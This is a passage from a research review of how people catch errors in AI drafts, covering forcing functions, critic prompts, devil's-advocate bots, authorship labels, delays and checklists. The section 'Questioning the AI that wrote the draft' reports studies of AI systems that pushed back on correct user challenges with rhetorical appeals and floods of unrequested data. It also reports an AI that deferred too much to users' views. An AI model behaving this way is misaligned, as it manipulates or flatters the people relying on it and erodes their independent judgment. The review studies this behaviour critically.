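The table compares the studies. For Buçinca and colleagues, "answer first" covers all three forcing functions. For Fogliato and colleagues, the last column covers only the findings on which radiologists were expected to agree. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Study | Right without AI | AI right | All items: AI first / answer first | AI wrong: AI first / answer first |
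|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | 42% | 75% | 56% / 57% | 8% / 27% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | – | 94% | 91% / 90% | 62% / 66% |
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | 70% | 83% | – | Worse with AI first |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | 12% | About 79% | – | Worse with AI first |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 87% | 85% / 82% | – |
| Heart sounds, reported by Neely | – | 90% falling to 0% | No gain from answering first | 65% / 52% |

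Much of the conflict disappears when overall accuracy is separated from accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong. Everett and colleagues measured overall scores with an AI that did better than the physicians. Moving towards that AI's answers usually helps, so physicians who saw them first should score the same or slightly higher overall. The trial could hardly have detected an improvement in catching the AI's errors. If the AI was wrong about 13% of the time and answering first raised accuracy on those errors by 20 points, the overall score would rise by only 2.6 points, far less than the 10-point difference the trial could reliably detect.

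However, the AI's accuracy cannot explain the heart-sound result, because the physicians who answered first still did worse in the final block, where there was no good advice to miss out on.

The physicians' skill without help might explain this. People who cannot classify a heart sound reliably have a low *a*, so recording their own answer first gives them little to check the AI's answer against. The task may have made matters worse. If it offered only two labels, an AI that is always wrong would have confirmed every wrong first answer and contradicted every right one. In the final block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and what they saw, which could have made many first answers wrong. Neely does not report how well the physicians did without AI, so this explanation remains a guess.

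Skill doesn't explain everything either. The physicians in the skin disease study gave the right disease as their first diagnosis only 12% of the time without AI, yet they too did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its suggestion before answering.

Answering first probably helps people resist wrong answers from an AI, provided they know enough to produce a useful answer themselves. The evidence that it raises overall accuracy is much weaker, and answering first may slightly lower accuracy when the AI is highly accurate.

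### Writing a text instead of choosing an answer

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with short answers. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tested forcing functions on generated text. They asked 34 employees of a large company to answer colleagues' questions about topics like parental leave and travel, using a reference document and an AI-suggested reply. Half of the suggested replies contained claims the document did not support.

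Some participants had to write their own reply before seeing the AI's. Others had to read the document first, and a third group saw the sentences most similar to the AI's reply highlighted. Each person had one of these forcing functions on four of the eight questions. None of the three significantly reduced the harm from the AI's wrong suggestions.

This is weak evidence against answering first, because only about eleven people tried each version. Participants also used text from only 13% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 92% of the sound ones, which left little room for improvement. Having the reference document on the screen must have helped them reject the wrong ones, and someone checking a market report may have nothing comparable.

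The study did find a problem that multiple-choice experiments cannot show, because a writer can keep two conflicting answers instead of choosing one. In a reply about booking a hotel for a private trip, one participant copied the AI's wrong statement that the corporate credit card was allowed, then added the correct instruction to use a personal card, so the reply contradicted itself. Anyone who writes first and then borrows from an AI's draft therefore needs to resolve each difference before merging the two texts.

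Another participant had no first answer to defend. Asked about benefits after returning to work from retirement, this person wrote, "I am sorry but I do not have that information," then saw the AI's wrong reply and rewrote it as their own. The person who orders a report on an unfamiliar market is in the same position for most of its 200 claims. It helps to write down the few things they know or can look up beforehand, but answering first doesn't protect them from errors in the rest.

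## Telling the checker to look for faults

Telling people to look for faults could change what they find, even though it gives them no new knowledge. They might check things they would have skipped, such as the source of a figure, and so get better at telling wrong claims from right ones. Or they might only become more willing to call any claim wrong, which is mostly what happened with the language model Llama 3 8B.

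An experiment to isolate the effect of a critic role on people would give everyone the same draft, information and time, and change only the instruction. The closest experiments also change something else, and they test different things. In some, the user has to criticise the draft. In others, the interface supplies the criticism, or the user puts criticisms to the AI that wrote the draft.

### Asking people to question the AI's work

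The smallest step a designer can take is to warn people that the AI can make mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified samples with the help of a biased AI, and some received this warning first. The warning reduced how much of the AI's bias they adopted. Afterwards, 93% of those who were warned said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. These percentages are self-reports rather than counts of errors caught, and the warning itself may have made people more likely to remember seeing errors.

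Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's work on five writing tasks, including an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article. For each task, people saw the AI's step-by-step plan, followed by a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft. The other two were sound. Everyone saw the same plans and drafts.

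Participants first rated how ready the work was. Then they did one of four things:

- **No prompt:** they clicked a button to proceed.
- **Assumptions:** they picked a step in the plan and worked out what the AI must have assumed about the task.
- **What if:** they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both:** they answered the assumptions prompt and then the what-if prompt.

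Finally, they rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. Ghosh and colleagues counted overreliance when someone accepted a faulty draft and underreliance when someone rejected a sound one. The experiment therefore measured both missed errors and something close to false corrections, but for whole drafts rather than single claims.

People who got the assumptions prompt had the lowest rates of both, but only the what-if group's overreliance was significantly higher than theirs. None of the three prompts differed reliably from the plain button, so the experiment is better evidence for choosing the assumptions prompt over the what-if prompt than for adding any prompt.

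A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and between tasks, seems to contradict the first. The table ranks the groups by unadjusted accuracy (how often they correctly judged whether a draft contained an error) and shows the adjusted figures beside the ranks.

| Prompt | People | Rank, unadjusted accuracy | Adjusted accuracy, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | 1 (best) | 33% |
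| Both | 59 | 2 | 42% |
| None | 60 | 3 | 52% |
| What if | 50 | 4 | 58% |

The order is reversed. So is the order of the tasks. People did worse on the faulty drafts in the first analysis and better on them in the second. Perhaps the second analysis counted wrong judgments but labelled them as right ones. In that case 33% is an error rate, and the assumptions group did best both times. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent, but they don't mention a reversal. If the figures are labelled correctly, the assumptions prompt made people less accurate.

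The prompts also differed in how much information they gave. For the assumptions prompt, GPT-4o had written a question for each step of the plan, with possible assumptions to choose from, while the what-if prompt used a fixed template. If the assumptions prompt helped, the extra text may be the reason. In separate interviews with 12 people, the assumptions prompt gave some participants a specific place to look, which a general instruction to be critical does not do. One participant had skimmed a draft and did not know where to start checking it. The prompt sent this person back to a step where the AI had apparently assumed access to information that the task did not provide. Others reopened source material they had passed over.

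People's own impressions were a poor guide to the prompts' effects. The four groups did not differ significantly in how much critical thinking they thought they had done. People found the double prompt more helpful than either prompt alone, though it did not significantly reduce overreliance. The researchers treated a changed readiness rating as a sign of recalibrated trust, but a rating can also change for the worse. More people changed their rating after the assumptions prompt than after the plain button, but this difference was no longer significant after adjustment.

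### Putting criticisms beside the draft

An interface can show users criticisms of an AI's suggestions. *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with "provocations", which are critiques of up to two sentences. In the study, 24 people shortlisted either charities for a grant or films for a family evening. The AI proposed criteria for ranking the options, and half the participants saw a provocation next to each criterion. One provocation described a problem with judging charities by past performance, and a participant said they had not considered that newer charities have had no time to build up a record.

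The task had no correct shortlist, so the study could not count errors caught or false corrections and instead compared what people did, said and chose. Shortlists varied more among people who saw provocations, but not significantly, and the two groups took almost the same number of actions in the interface (155 and 152). The evidence for provocations comes from what people said while they worked.

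In the questionnaire, however, people who saw provocations agreed less that they had considered whether the AI's suggestion could be wrong, averaging 3.08 out of 5 compared with 4.08 for people who saw none. They also agreed more that the system "provides security". With 12 people in each group and more than 30 questions, a few such differences could arise by chance. But another plausible explanation is that a criticism printed beside a suggestion can give the impression that the suggestion has already been checked. Drosos and colleagues likewise suspect that people relied too much on the provocations.

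Provocations are also easy to ignore. One participant was used to seeing "fluff" warnings and skipping them. Another, who knew the subject, found that the provocations only repeated what they already knew.

People find it harder to ignore a critic that replies to them. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) put 350 people into 120 small groups and asked them to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction alone and then saw one from an AI. The group then discussed the case in a chat, and the majority's final prediction counted as the group's decision.

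In most groups, a devil's advocate run on GPT-3.5 joined the chat. It opposed either the AI's prediction or the group's initial majority, and it either asked three critical questions at the start or replied throughout the discussion. Chiang and colleagues measured how often groups followed the AI when it was wrong, which shows how often they missed errors, and when it was right, which shows how often they rejected good answers.

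Only the devil's advocate that opposed the AI and kept replying raised accuracy significantly compared with no devil's advocate (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because with four designs tested, there was nearly a one in five chance that at least one would pass the usual threshold by luck. No design significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong predictions, so it isn't clear that the critic helped them catch the AI's errors. Groups with this devil's advocate also wrote about 200 more words than groups with none, and the longer discussion may have mattered more than the opposition. They rated their own performance lowest, although they were the most accurate.

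The devil's advocate that opposed the AI did so whether or not the AI was right. Given how the researchers selected the cases, the AI was right on about 56% of them, so the objections had a sound basis 44% of the time. In the market report, an advocate that objected to all 200 claims would be right about 10 of them. Readers would soon stop listening, as some of Chiang's participants did when the devil's advocate repeated itself. (An AI critic that reads a draft and lists the particular errors it finds is a different tool.)

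### Whether the critic has to mean it

Psychologists have long doubted whether people assigned to criticize are as effective as people who actually disagree. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) cites Nemeth and colleagues (2001), among others, for the objection that assigned dissent encourages discussion but lacks authenticity. It can also make the group less accepting of the person assigned to dissent. Chiang and colleagues draw on the same research, writing that dissent is most powerful when it is sincere and that role-players find sincere dissent hard to imitate.

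Someone checking a draft alone could have a similar problem. If they think the market report is fine but have promised to find faults, they might query two vague phrases and a missing date, feel they have done the job, and stop.

One response is to have an AI argue the opposing side, since it has no standing in the group to lose. But a model instructed to disagree is still playing a role. Chiang and colleagues had hoped that a language model could offer genuine opposing views. Theirs had no significant effect when it opposed the group's majority, and they suggest that a lack of authenticity may be one reason.

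Another reply is that assigned dissent can be better than none even if it is weaker than sincere dissent. Chiang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which assigned dissent led to better decisions.

A critic's sincerity probably also matters less for checking facts than for changing minds. If a half-hearted critic opens the source and finds that the market grew by 7%, not 12%, the 12% figure is wrong whatever the critic believed beforehand. It therefore makes sense to ask an assigned critic for evidence. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) partly does this in its instructions for an AI devil's advocate. The AI has to argue for a rival to the group's favourite job applicant, but it must stick to factual differences and may not invent attributes.

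### Questioning the AI that wrote the draft

Many people check a draft by asking the AI whether it is sure. *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (Randazzo et al., 2025) examined what can happen next in a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When users challenged the AI's analysis, it argued harder instead of reconsidering, with appeals to its credibility, to logic and to emotion, even when it was wrong, according to *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026). A summary in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the AI also gave users large amounts of data and analysis they had not asked for, which could lead them to override their own expert judgment. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

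These findings show a weakness in checking an AI's work by challenging it, but they describe only how the AI replied. They don't provide a detection rate or show how many errors the consultants would have caught by other means. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that the AI's behaviour conflicts with a system in which the human is supposed to exercise independent judgment.

The consultants acted as critics, but they had not separated drafting from checking, because the AI that wrote the draft also supplied the evidence for checking it. Suppose the person with the market report doubts that the market grew by 12%. The AI replies with three paragraphs on rising incomes and new online shops, plus a table of related figures. All of that could also be true if the market had grown by 7%. The person now has more to read and more reasons to accept the claim, so they drop a well-founded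 doubt without having seen where the 12% came from.

An AI that backed down at every challenge would be no better. If the person wrongly doubted a correct figure, the AI would agree and replace it, making a false correction. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI gave too much weight to the user's view, and with the consultants it gave too little. In both cases, users could learn little about who was right from whether the AI agreed with them.

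A better way to challenge the AI is to ask for something the user can check outside the conversation, such as the publication and page where the figure appears. The user then has to open the publication, because the AI can invent a reference as easily as a growth rate.

### Who the checker thinks wrote the draft

People also check differently depending on whose work they think they are reading. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche and colleagues (2016) asked people to solve reasoning problems and give an argument for each answer. Later, the participants judged answers and arguments that supposedly came from someone else, but one of them was their own. More than half of those who did not notice this rejected their own argument.

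People who thought someone else had written their work were also more likely to reject it when their answer had been wrong than when it had been right. The experiment therefore provides evidence about false corrections as well as caught errors, and changing the supposed author seems to have done more than make people generally suspicious. Nobody had given them new information or told them to be critical. The method depends on deception, however, because people who reread their own work as if a stranger had written it still know that they wrote it.

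*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) found that people can be softer on an AI than on a colleague, though one might expect them to be hard on an AI's draft because it is someone else's work. In the study, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise that had already received 5 out of 10. Some read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI had. A list marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair grade. The fair grade was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too generous.

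When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair grade, and those who thought an AI had given it ended up 1.58 points away. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague group's 1.38 points. When the grade was too generous, whether teachers thought it came from a colleague or an AI made no significant difference.

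Every grade in the experiment was wrong, so the experiment could measure how far people corrected errors but not whether they would also change correct grades. The teachers had an easier job than most people who check AI work, because the list nearly gave them the answer. Even so, many corrected only part of the error under either label.

On average, teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, but the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers saw strictness as a sign of competence. Teachers who rated the grader's ability higher tended to make smaller corrections, but they gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so the ratings may partly be a way of justifying that choice. The effect of the AI label on harsh grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, though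 the differences between groups are uncertain.

Labels affect editing too. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to edit abstracts of scientific papers for a hypothetical conference. People had written some of the abstracts and an AI had written the others, but only half of the editors knew which they were editing. Other researchers then decided whether to accept the edited versions.

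When editors weren't told who had written the abstracts, they changed the AI's less than the human ones, partly because they found the AI's more readable. Labelling the abstracts made the amount of editing similar, mostly because editors changed the human abstracts less once they knew a person had written them. In one example, about software for manipulating 3D shapes, the label cut the measured amount of editing from 300 to 100 for the human abstract and raised it from 99 to 120 for the AI's.

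Hazra and colleagues measured edits and acceptance but did not count errors caught or false corrections. Reviewers were as likely to accept abstracts that began as AI drafts as those that began as human drafts. Many of the edits concerned style, such as making sentences flow better, so an abstract could be heavily edited and still contain a wrong result.

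## Waiting before the review

People use the word "delay" for three different things, and evidence about one of them may not apply to the others.

A gap is time spent away from a finished draft before checking it, such as a night or a fortnight. Memory of the draft is supposed to fade in the meantime, so that the person reads the words on the page instead of the ones they remember or intended. (Opening a new AI session is not a rest, because an AI doesn't get tired.)

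A pause is a wait before the AI's answer appears, during which the person can think the question through. This is a looser form of answering first, because the person doesn't have to write anything down.

Extra time means a longer check with the answer in view. The usual argument for it is based on anchoring. According to *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), moving away from the first answer takes effort, and people short of time may stop too early.

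Someone could leave a market report overnight and still spend only ten minutes checking it, or spend two hours checking it as soon as it arrives.

### Putting the draft away

The evidence on waiting before a review comes from proofreading. Daneman and Stainton (1993) had people spend 30 minutes writing an essay on student life. Twenty minutes later, they proofread their own essay, an unfamiliar essay by someone else, or someone else's essay that they had first read in an error-free version. One error was "The best part of student like is socializing."

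People found fewer errors in their own essays than in new ones, but they found the most errors in essays they had previewed. Knowing a text therefore helped when someone else had written it.

A second experiment lengthened the interval to two weeks. Daneman and Stainton concluded that writers probably miss their own errors because they know the text extremely well, not because they wrote it. This favours waiting, since familiarity with a text fades over time. However, the two intervals were tested in separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments could have affected the comparison. Neither experiment tested an overnight gap.

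The disadvantage of proofreading one's own writing may also be small. *Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading* reports two later experiments that tracked people's eye movements. In the first, people were no worse at proofreading their own writing than other people's. In the second, the researchers had people study their own texts to become overfamiliar with them, but the disadvantage was still weak and not statistically significant. If writers proofread their own work about as well as anyone else's, there is little disadvantage for a waiting period to reduce.

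The same experiments showed that people miss wrong words more often than misspellings. AI drafts contain few misspellings, so the slips that remain are mostly the kind people miss more often. But the proofreading studies have little bearing on factual errors, because anyone who knows English can see that "student like" is wrong, but can't tell from the wording of a market report that a growth figure is false.

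### Making people wait for the answer

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, gave people simple visual recognition tasks with advice from an algorithm, and varied how quickly the advice came. When it came slowly, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they often used the wait to think about the task and compare how they and the algorithm made their estimates. The wait seems to have helped people judge the algorithms better, rather than making them more suspicious in general. But telling good algorithms from bad ones is easier than finding the few wrong answers of an AI that is usually right.

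Slowness can also make people trust an algorithm less, whatever its quality. In seven studies with 1,928 people, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, 2020) found that people judged slow predictions from algorithms less accurate and were less willing to rely on them. People judged slow predictions from humans more accurate. One possible reason for the conflict with Park and colleagues is that people looking at a picture can make their own estimate while they wait, but people waiting for a prediction may have less to work on.

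Waiting longer for a language model's answer can make the answer seem more thoughtful. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which all the answers came from the same model. People who waited 2 seconds for an answer to begin rated the answers as less thoughtful than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds did.

In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found a much larger effect on a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The site showed stored answers all at once to some visitors and streamed the same text to others, as if someone were typing it. Excluding ties, the streamed version won 57% of its votes and the instant version won 29%. Visitors also called the instant version incorrect more often.

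Neither experiment measured how many errors people caught, but both show that people judge an answer's quality partly by how it arrives. A pause could therefore make a wrong answer seem more carefully considered. Chen and colleagues also found that visitors who waited longer were less likely to ask a second question, which is one way to probe an answer. The chance fell by 1.3 percentage points each time the wait for a first exchange doubled.

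*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested waits before and after the AI's answer. People answered each science question alone, saw the AI's answer and then answered again. After each question they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10. In one condition, people whose trust had fallen below 5 saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the AI's next answer. This didn't make them more accurate or noticeably better at deciding when to rely on the AI. In another condition, people whose trust had risen above 8 had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer before they could answer again. They accepted fewer wrong answers, and their accuracy improved.

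Srinivasan and Thomason's results do not show that a wait works only after the AI's answer, because their two waits had opposite purposes. The earlier one was meant to stop distrustful people from rejecting good advice, so it did not test whether pauses help people catch errors. Everyone had also already recorded their own answer, which left the earlier wait with little to add. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people in the waiting condition had not answered first, and a 30-second wait did not differ reliably from answering first.

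### Allowing more time for the check

The 10 seconds after the answer were, in effect, extra time to check it. Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, directly varied checking time. They trained 47 online workers to predict whether a student would pass a class, and told them the AI helping them was 85% accurate. The workers then judged 36 students with the AI's prediction in view. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and could not move on early.

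For eight of the students, the researchers reversed the AI's correct prediction. Workers disagreed with 48% of these planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. By the researchers' analysis, the true gain from the extra 15 seconds could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 27 percentage points. On the other 28 students, workers disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time under either time limit, so the extra time did not make them more suspicious in general.

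However, the AI's own predictions were wrong for seven of those 28 students. Even if all of the workers' disagreements with the AI had been about those seven, they would have caught only about 40% of its natural errors. The planted errors were easier to catch because the researchers had picked cases of medium difficulty that the AI originally got right. Extra time seems to help people use knowledge they already have.

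A larger experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. Some participants had 25 seconds for each student when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Others had about 18 seconds for every student, or a random mix of 10 and 25. The table shows accuracy for students the AI got wrong with low confidence.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, random mix of 10 and 25 seconds | 36.2% |
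| AI, about 18 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI, 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| AI, 25 seconds, and told that the AI's confidence was low | 43.8% |

When people could see the AI's wrong answer, they were hardly more accurate with 25 seconds than with 18. People without AI also had 25 seconds and did far better, so a shortage of time cannot explain most of the lost accuracy. Telling people that the AI was unsure helped more, but recovered less than a third of the loss. It also showed them where errors were likely, and no group got this information without the matching time limits, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the information from that of the time limits. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group.

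Another way to test this idea is to give people less time. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task on the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half the images.

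The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of 560 cases (7%), an expert who had been right without advice gave a wrong estimate after seeing wrong advice. Half of these cases occurred under the countdown, so time pressure did not make such reversals more common. The errors did seem larger under time pressure, as the final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but each average covers only 19 cases.

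Across all the images, experts also moved further towards the AI's estimate under the countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), they averaged 0.55 with the countdown and 0.49 without. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) later analysed the same data in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They found that the AI's figure carried nearly as much weight as the expert's own first estimate, and that it carried more weight under time pressure.

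No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may have occurred simply because people are inconsistent when they judge the same image twice. The AI also made estimates more accurate on average, and relying on it when time is short is often sensible. The study is better evidence that hurrying increases reliance on AI than that a longer check would catch more errors.

### Is the person who prompts a draft its author or a new reader?

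The case for waiting before the review depends on how closely someone who prompts an AI resembles the essay writers in the proofreading studies. The person prompting chose the subject and knows what they wanted, but the AI chose the words, and in the market report the person did not know most of the facts.

If a prompter is like an author, they may read their intentions into the draft. Say they asked for figures for online sales and the AI gave figures for all sales. With the request fresh in their mind, they may take "sales" to mean online sales. A day later, they might notice that the draft doesn't specify online sales, provided they kept the request to compare it with.

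If a prompter is like a new reader, they have no intended wording to forget, so waiting before the review should help little. An invented growth figure will look just as plausible a day later. Proofreaders did better on essays they had previewed, but this doesn't show that an earlier reading would help a prompter, because those proofreaders had previewed the text without its errors. A prompter never sees an error-free version, and what they remember from a first reading includes the false claims.

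An experiment suggests that people who prompt an AI to write for them can know their material less well than people who write it themselves. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read a set of documents and write an essay justifying a decision about a civic problem. Some had a language model from the start, some got it only for the last third of the time, and some never had it.

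People who had the model from the start wrote better essays when given 10 minutes, but with 30 minutes, those who began alone wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents. The extra time greatly improved the essays and recall of people who began alone but did little for the others. Zhi and colleagues did not test how well people found errors in a draft. Still, someone who remembers less of the sources has less to check a draft against, and leaving the draft overnight will not help them recall what they never took in.

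How much people gain from waiting before they review an AI draft probably depends on how much they shaped it. Someone who types one line and receives 3,000 words is close to a new reader. Someone who supplies an outline and rewrites half the paragraphs over ten rounds is closer to an author, and has more to gain from putting the draft away. Even then, waiting is likely to help them notice bad wording and departures from the request, but not false facts.

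### The trial that would settle it

No published trial appears to compare people who review AI drafts immediately with people who review them after hours or days. In such a trial, each participant would first prompt an AI for a report based on a set of sources. As in the test by Peh and colleagues, the report would contain planted errors and true but surprising claims. The planted errors should include wrong words, unsupported claims, omissions and departures from the request, because waiting may help people catch some of these and not others.

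The researchers would randomly assign people to check the draft immediately, the next day or two weeks later, and give everyone the same amount of time to check it. Participants should not see the draft or research the subject while they wait, because an apparent benefit of waiting might then come from what they looked up.

Half of each group should check the draft they prompted, and the other half should check a draft that someone else prompted. If waiting overnight helps only because people are more alert after sleep, it should help both halves about equally. If it helps because people forget what they meant, it should help more when they check their own drafts.

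The trial would have to be fairly large. Distinguishing a detection rate of 50% from one of 60% takes about 390 planted errors per group if each error is an independent test. But one person's results aren't independent, because some people check more carefully than others. With ten errors per person and a modest correlation of 0.2 between one person's catches, each group would need about 110 people instead of 39. The researchers would also have to report how many people never came back for the delayed check, since those who return may be more conscientious.

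Ideally, participants would repeat the exercise over several weeks. People may check carefully the first time they set a draft aside, but by the twentieth draft the next-day check could have become a formality. Trials of AI assistance seldom look for such changes. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with continued use.

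## Checklists and prompts that point to likely errors

Unlike waiting before a review, a checklist can give the checker hints about where the errors are. It can remind people to look for what is missing from the draft, such as a competitor, and direct them to parts they would have skimmed. It also sets a minimum amount of work, because someone who follows the list can't stop after one reading just because the draft seemed fine.

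The detection rate that a checklist achieves depends on the list and on how people use it. Let *c* be the share of the draft's errors that the list covers, *u* the share of its checks that people really carry out, and *r* the share of covered errors they find when they do. Leaving aside errors that people notice without the list,

*d* = *c* × *u* × *r*

If a list covers 80% of the errors in the market report, and the checker carries out half of the checks and finds three quarters of the errors those checks cover, the checker catches 30% of all the errors. A general question such as "Have you considered alternatives?" covers almost any error but gives little help in finding one. "Does each citation exist and support its sentence?" covers fewer errors, but the checker knows exactly what to do.

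### General questions and specific ones

Most of the evidence comes from medical diagnosis. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) pointed out in 2020 that the most successful medical checklists consist of very specific tasks. The checklist for preventing central-line infections, for example, begins with hand washing. Such lists prevent slips, where people know what to do but forget or skip a step. A wrong diagnosis often has a different cause, such as a lack of knowledge, and the popular checklist question "What else can it be?" doesn't point to what the doctor missed.

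Believing an invented growth figure is not itself a skipped step, but failing to open the source is, and a checklist can prevent that.

*Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues, 2015) compared a specific checklist with a general instruction to check. Sixteen cardiology residents interpreted 12 electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and then checked their own interpretations. For half of the ECGs, they were told only to check silently, and for the other half they had to go through six features, such as rate and rhythm.

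Checking with the list reduced errors by an average of 0.27 per ECG, compared with 0.04 without it. The residents started with about 1.5 errors per ECG, so these reductions were roughly 18% and 3%. Both figures are net of any new errors introduced during the check.

Residents took 32 seconds with the checklist and 21 without it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at more of the ECG's 12 leads when they used it (65% compared with 55%). Sibbald and colleagues acknowledge that the extra time alone could explain the benefit. They also describe an earlier experiment with a simulator for heart examinations, in which a checklist helped physicians who could examine the simulator again but not those who had to go through the list from memory.

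General lists have done worse. AHRQ describes a randomised trial of four questions known as SLOW, which include "Sure about that? Why?" and "what if the opposite is true?" The questions had no effect on diagnostic accuracy. Shimizu and colleagues had medical students use either a list of possible diagnoses for the case or a general list with items such as taking a "diagnostic time out". Only the specific list improved accuracy on difficult cases. Using a checklist lowered accuracy on easy cases, so checklists may also do harm when an AI draft is mostly right.

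Reviews of the field also favour specific lists, but less clearly. Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, in *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, found 14 studies that measured whether checklists reduced errors. Lists containing concrete tasks reduced errors in five of seven studies, compared with four of ten for lists aimed at the clinician's thinking (some lists combined the two). But four of the five successes came from Sibbald's work, and only two of the six randomised trials in the review showed a significant improvement. In one of those two, clinicians using a list of commonly missed findings detected 50.1% of the abnormalities on X-rays that had several, compared with 41.9% without the list.

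Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, gathered 29 experiments with 2,732 participants. After they removed three studies that trained people with the tool beforehand, the average gain in diagnostic accuracy was 0.20 standard deviations, which means a typical person with such a tool would do better than about 58% of people without one. No type of tool did significantly better than another, so the advantage of specific lists is plausible but not established. In 2020, AHRQ concluded that diagnostic checklists were "not ready for use in clinical practice".

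The best-known test in software was also discouraging. *Testing the value of checklists in code inspections* (Hatton, 2008) analysed 308 inspections by industrial engineers over three years and found no evidence that checklists significantly improved them. The engineers differed by a factor of ten in how many faults they found per hour, and who did the inspection mattered far more than whether they had a checklist.

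### Errors that the list leaves out

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested what happens when a list is incomplete. They had 90 medical students diagnose six simulated patients with shortness of breath. Some students only gave a diagnosis. Others had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. A third group did the same with a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the right one in only half the cases. The researchers warned this group that the right diagnosis might be missing.

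| Help | Right diagnosis | Time per case (min:sec) | Confidence (10–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 2:59 | 59 |
| Prompt to write down alternatives | 53% | 3:28 | 65 |
| List containing the right diagnosis | 75% | 3:52 | 73 |
| List without the right diagnosis | 43% | 4:20 | 68 |

The general prompt made no significant difference. The list helped a great deal when it contained the right diagnosis, though students still got a quarter of those cases wrong. When the right diagnosis was missing from the list, students were right slightly less often than those with no help, though that difference could be due to chance. If these figures are accurate, such a list would do more good than harm if it contained the right diagnosis in more than about a fifth of cases.

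More worryingly, students with an incomplete list felt surer than students without help but were no more accurate, even though they spent longer. Someone who has ticked every box for the market report may likewise feel surer of a claim that none of the boxes covered.

### Turning a vague instruction into five checks

Suppose an AI has condensed a 40-page market study into two pages, and the person who asked for the summary has a note that reads "Review carefully before sending." A more useful note would be:

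1. Open every source that the summary cites. Confirm that it exists and supports the sentence.
2. Find every number in the study and write the page beside it. Compare the unit, the year and what the number counts.
3. List the study's main findings from its own headings and conclusions, with the summary out of sight. Then look for each finding in the summary.
4. Compare how certain and how general each conclusion is in the study and in the summary.
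5. Reread the original request and mark anything the summary leaves out or replaces with something else.

The second check has to include the unit, because a number's digits can match the source when its unit doesn't. Al-Khafaji and colleagues report that Sibbald's checklist corrected 27% of ECG errors, compared with 4% without it, but the original figures are 0.27 and 0.04 errors *per ECG*. A checker who searched only for "27" and "4" would probably have missed the mistake.

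Writing down page numbers makes it harder to tick off the check without opening the study. The third check is a small answer-first step meant to catch omissions.

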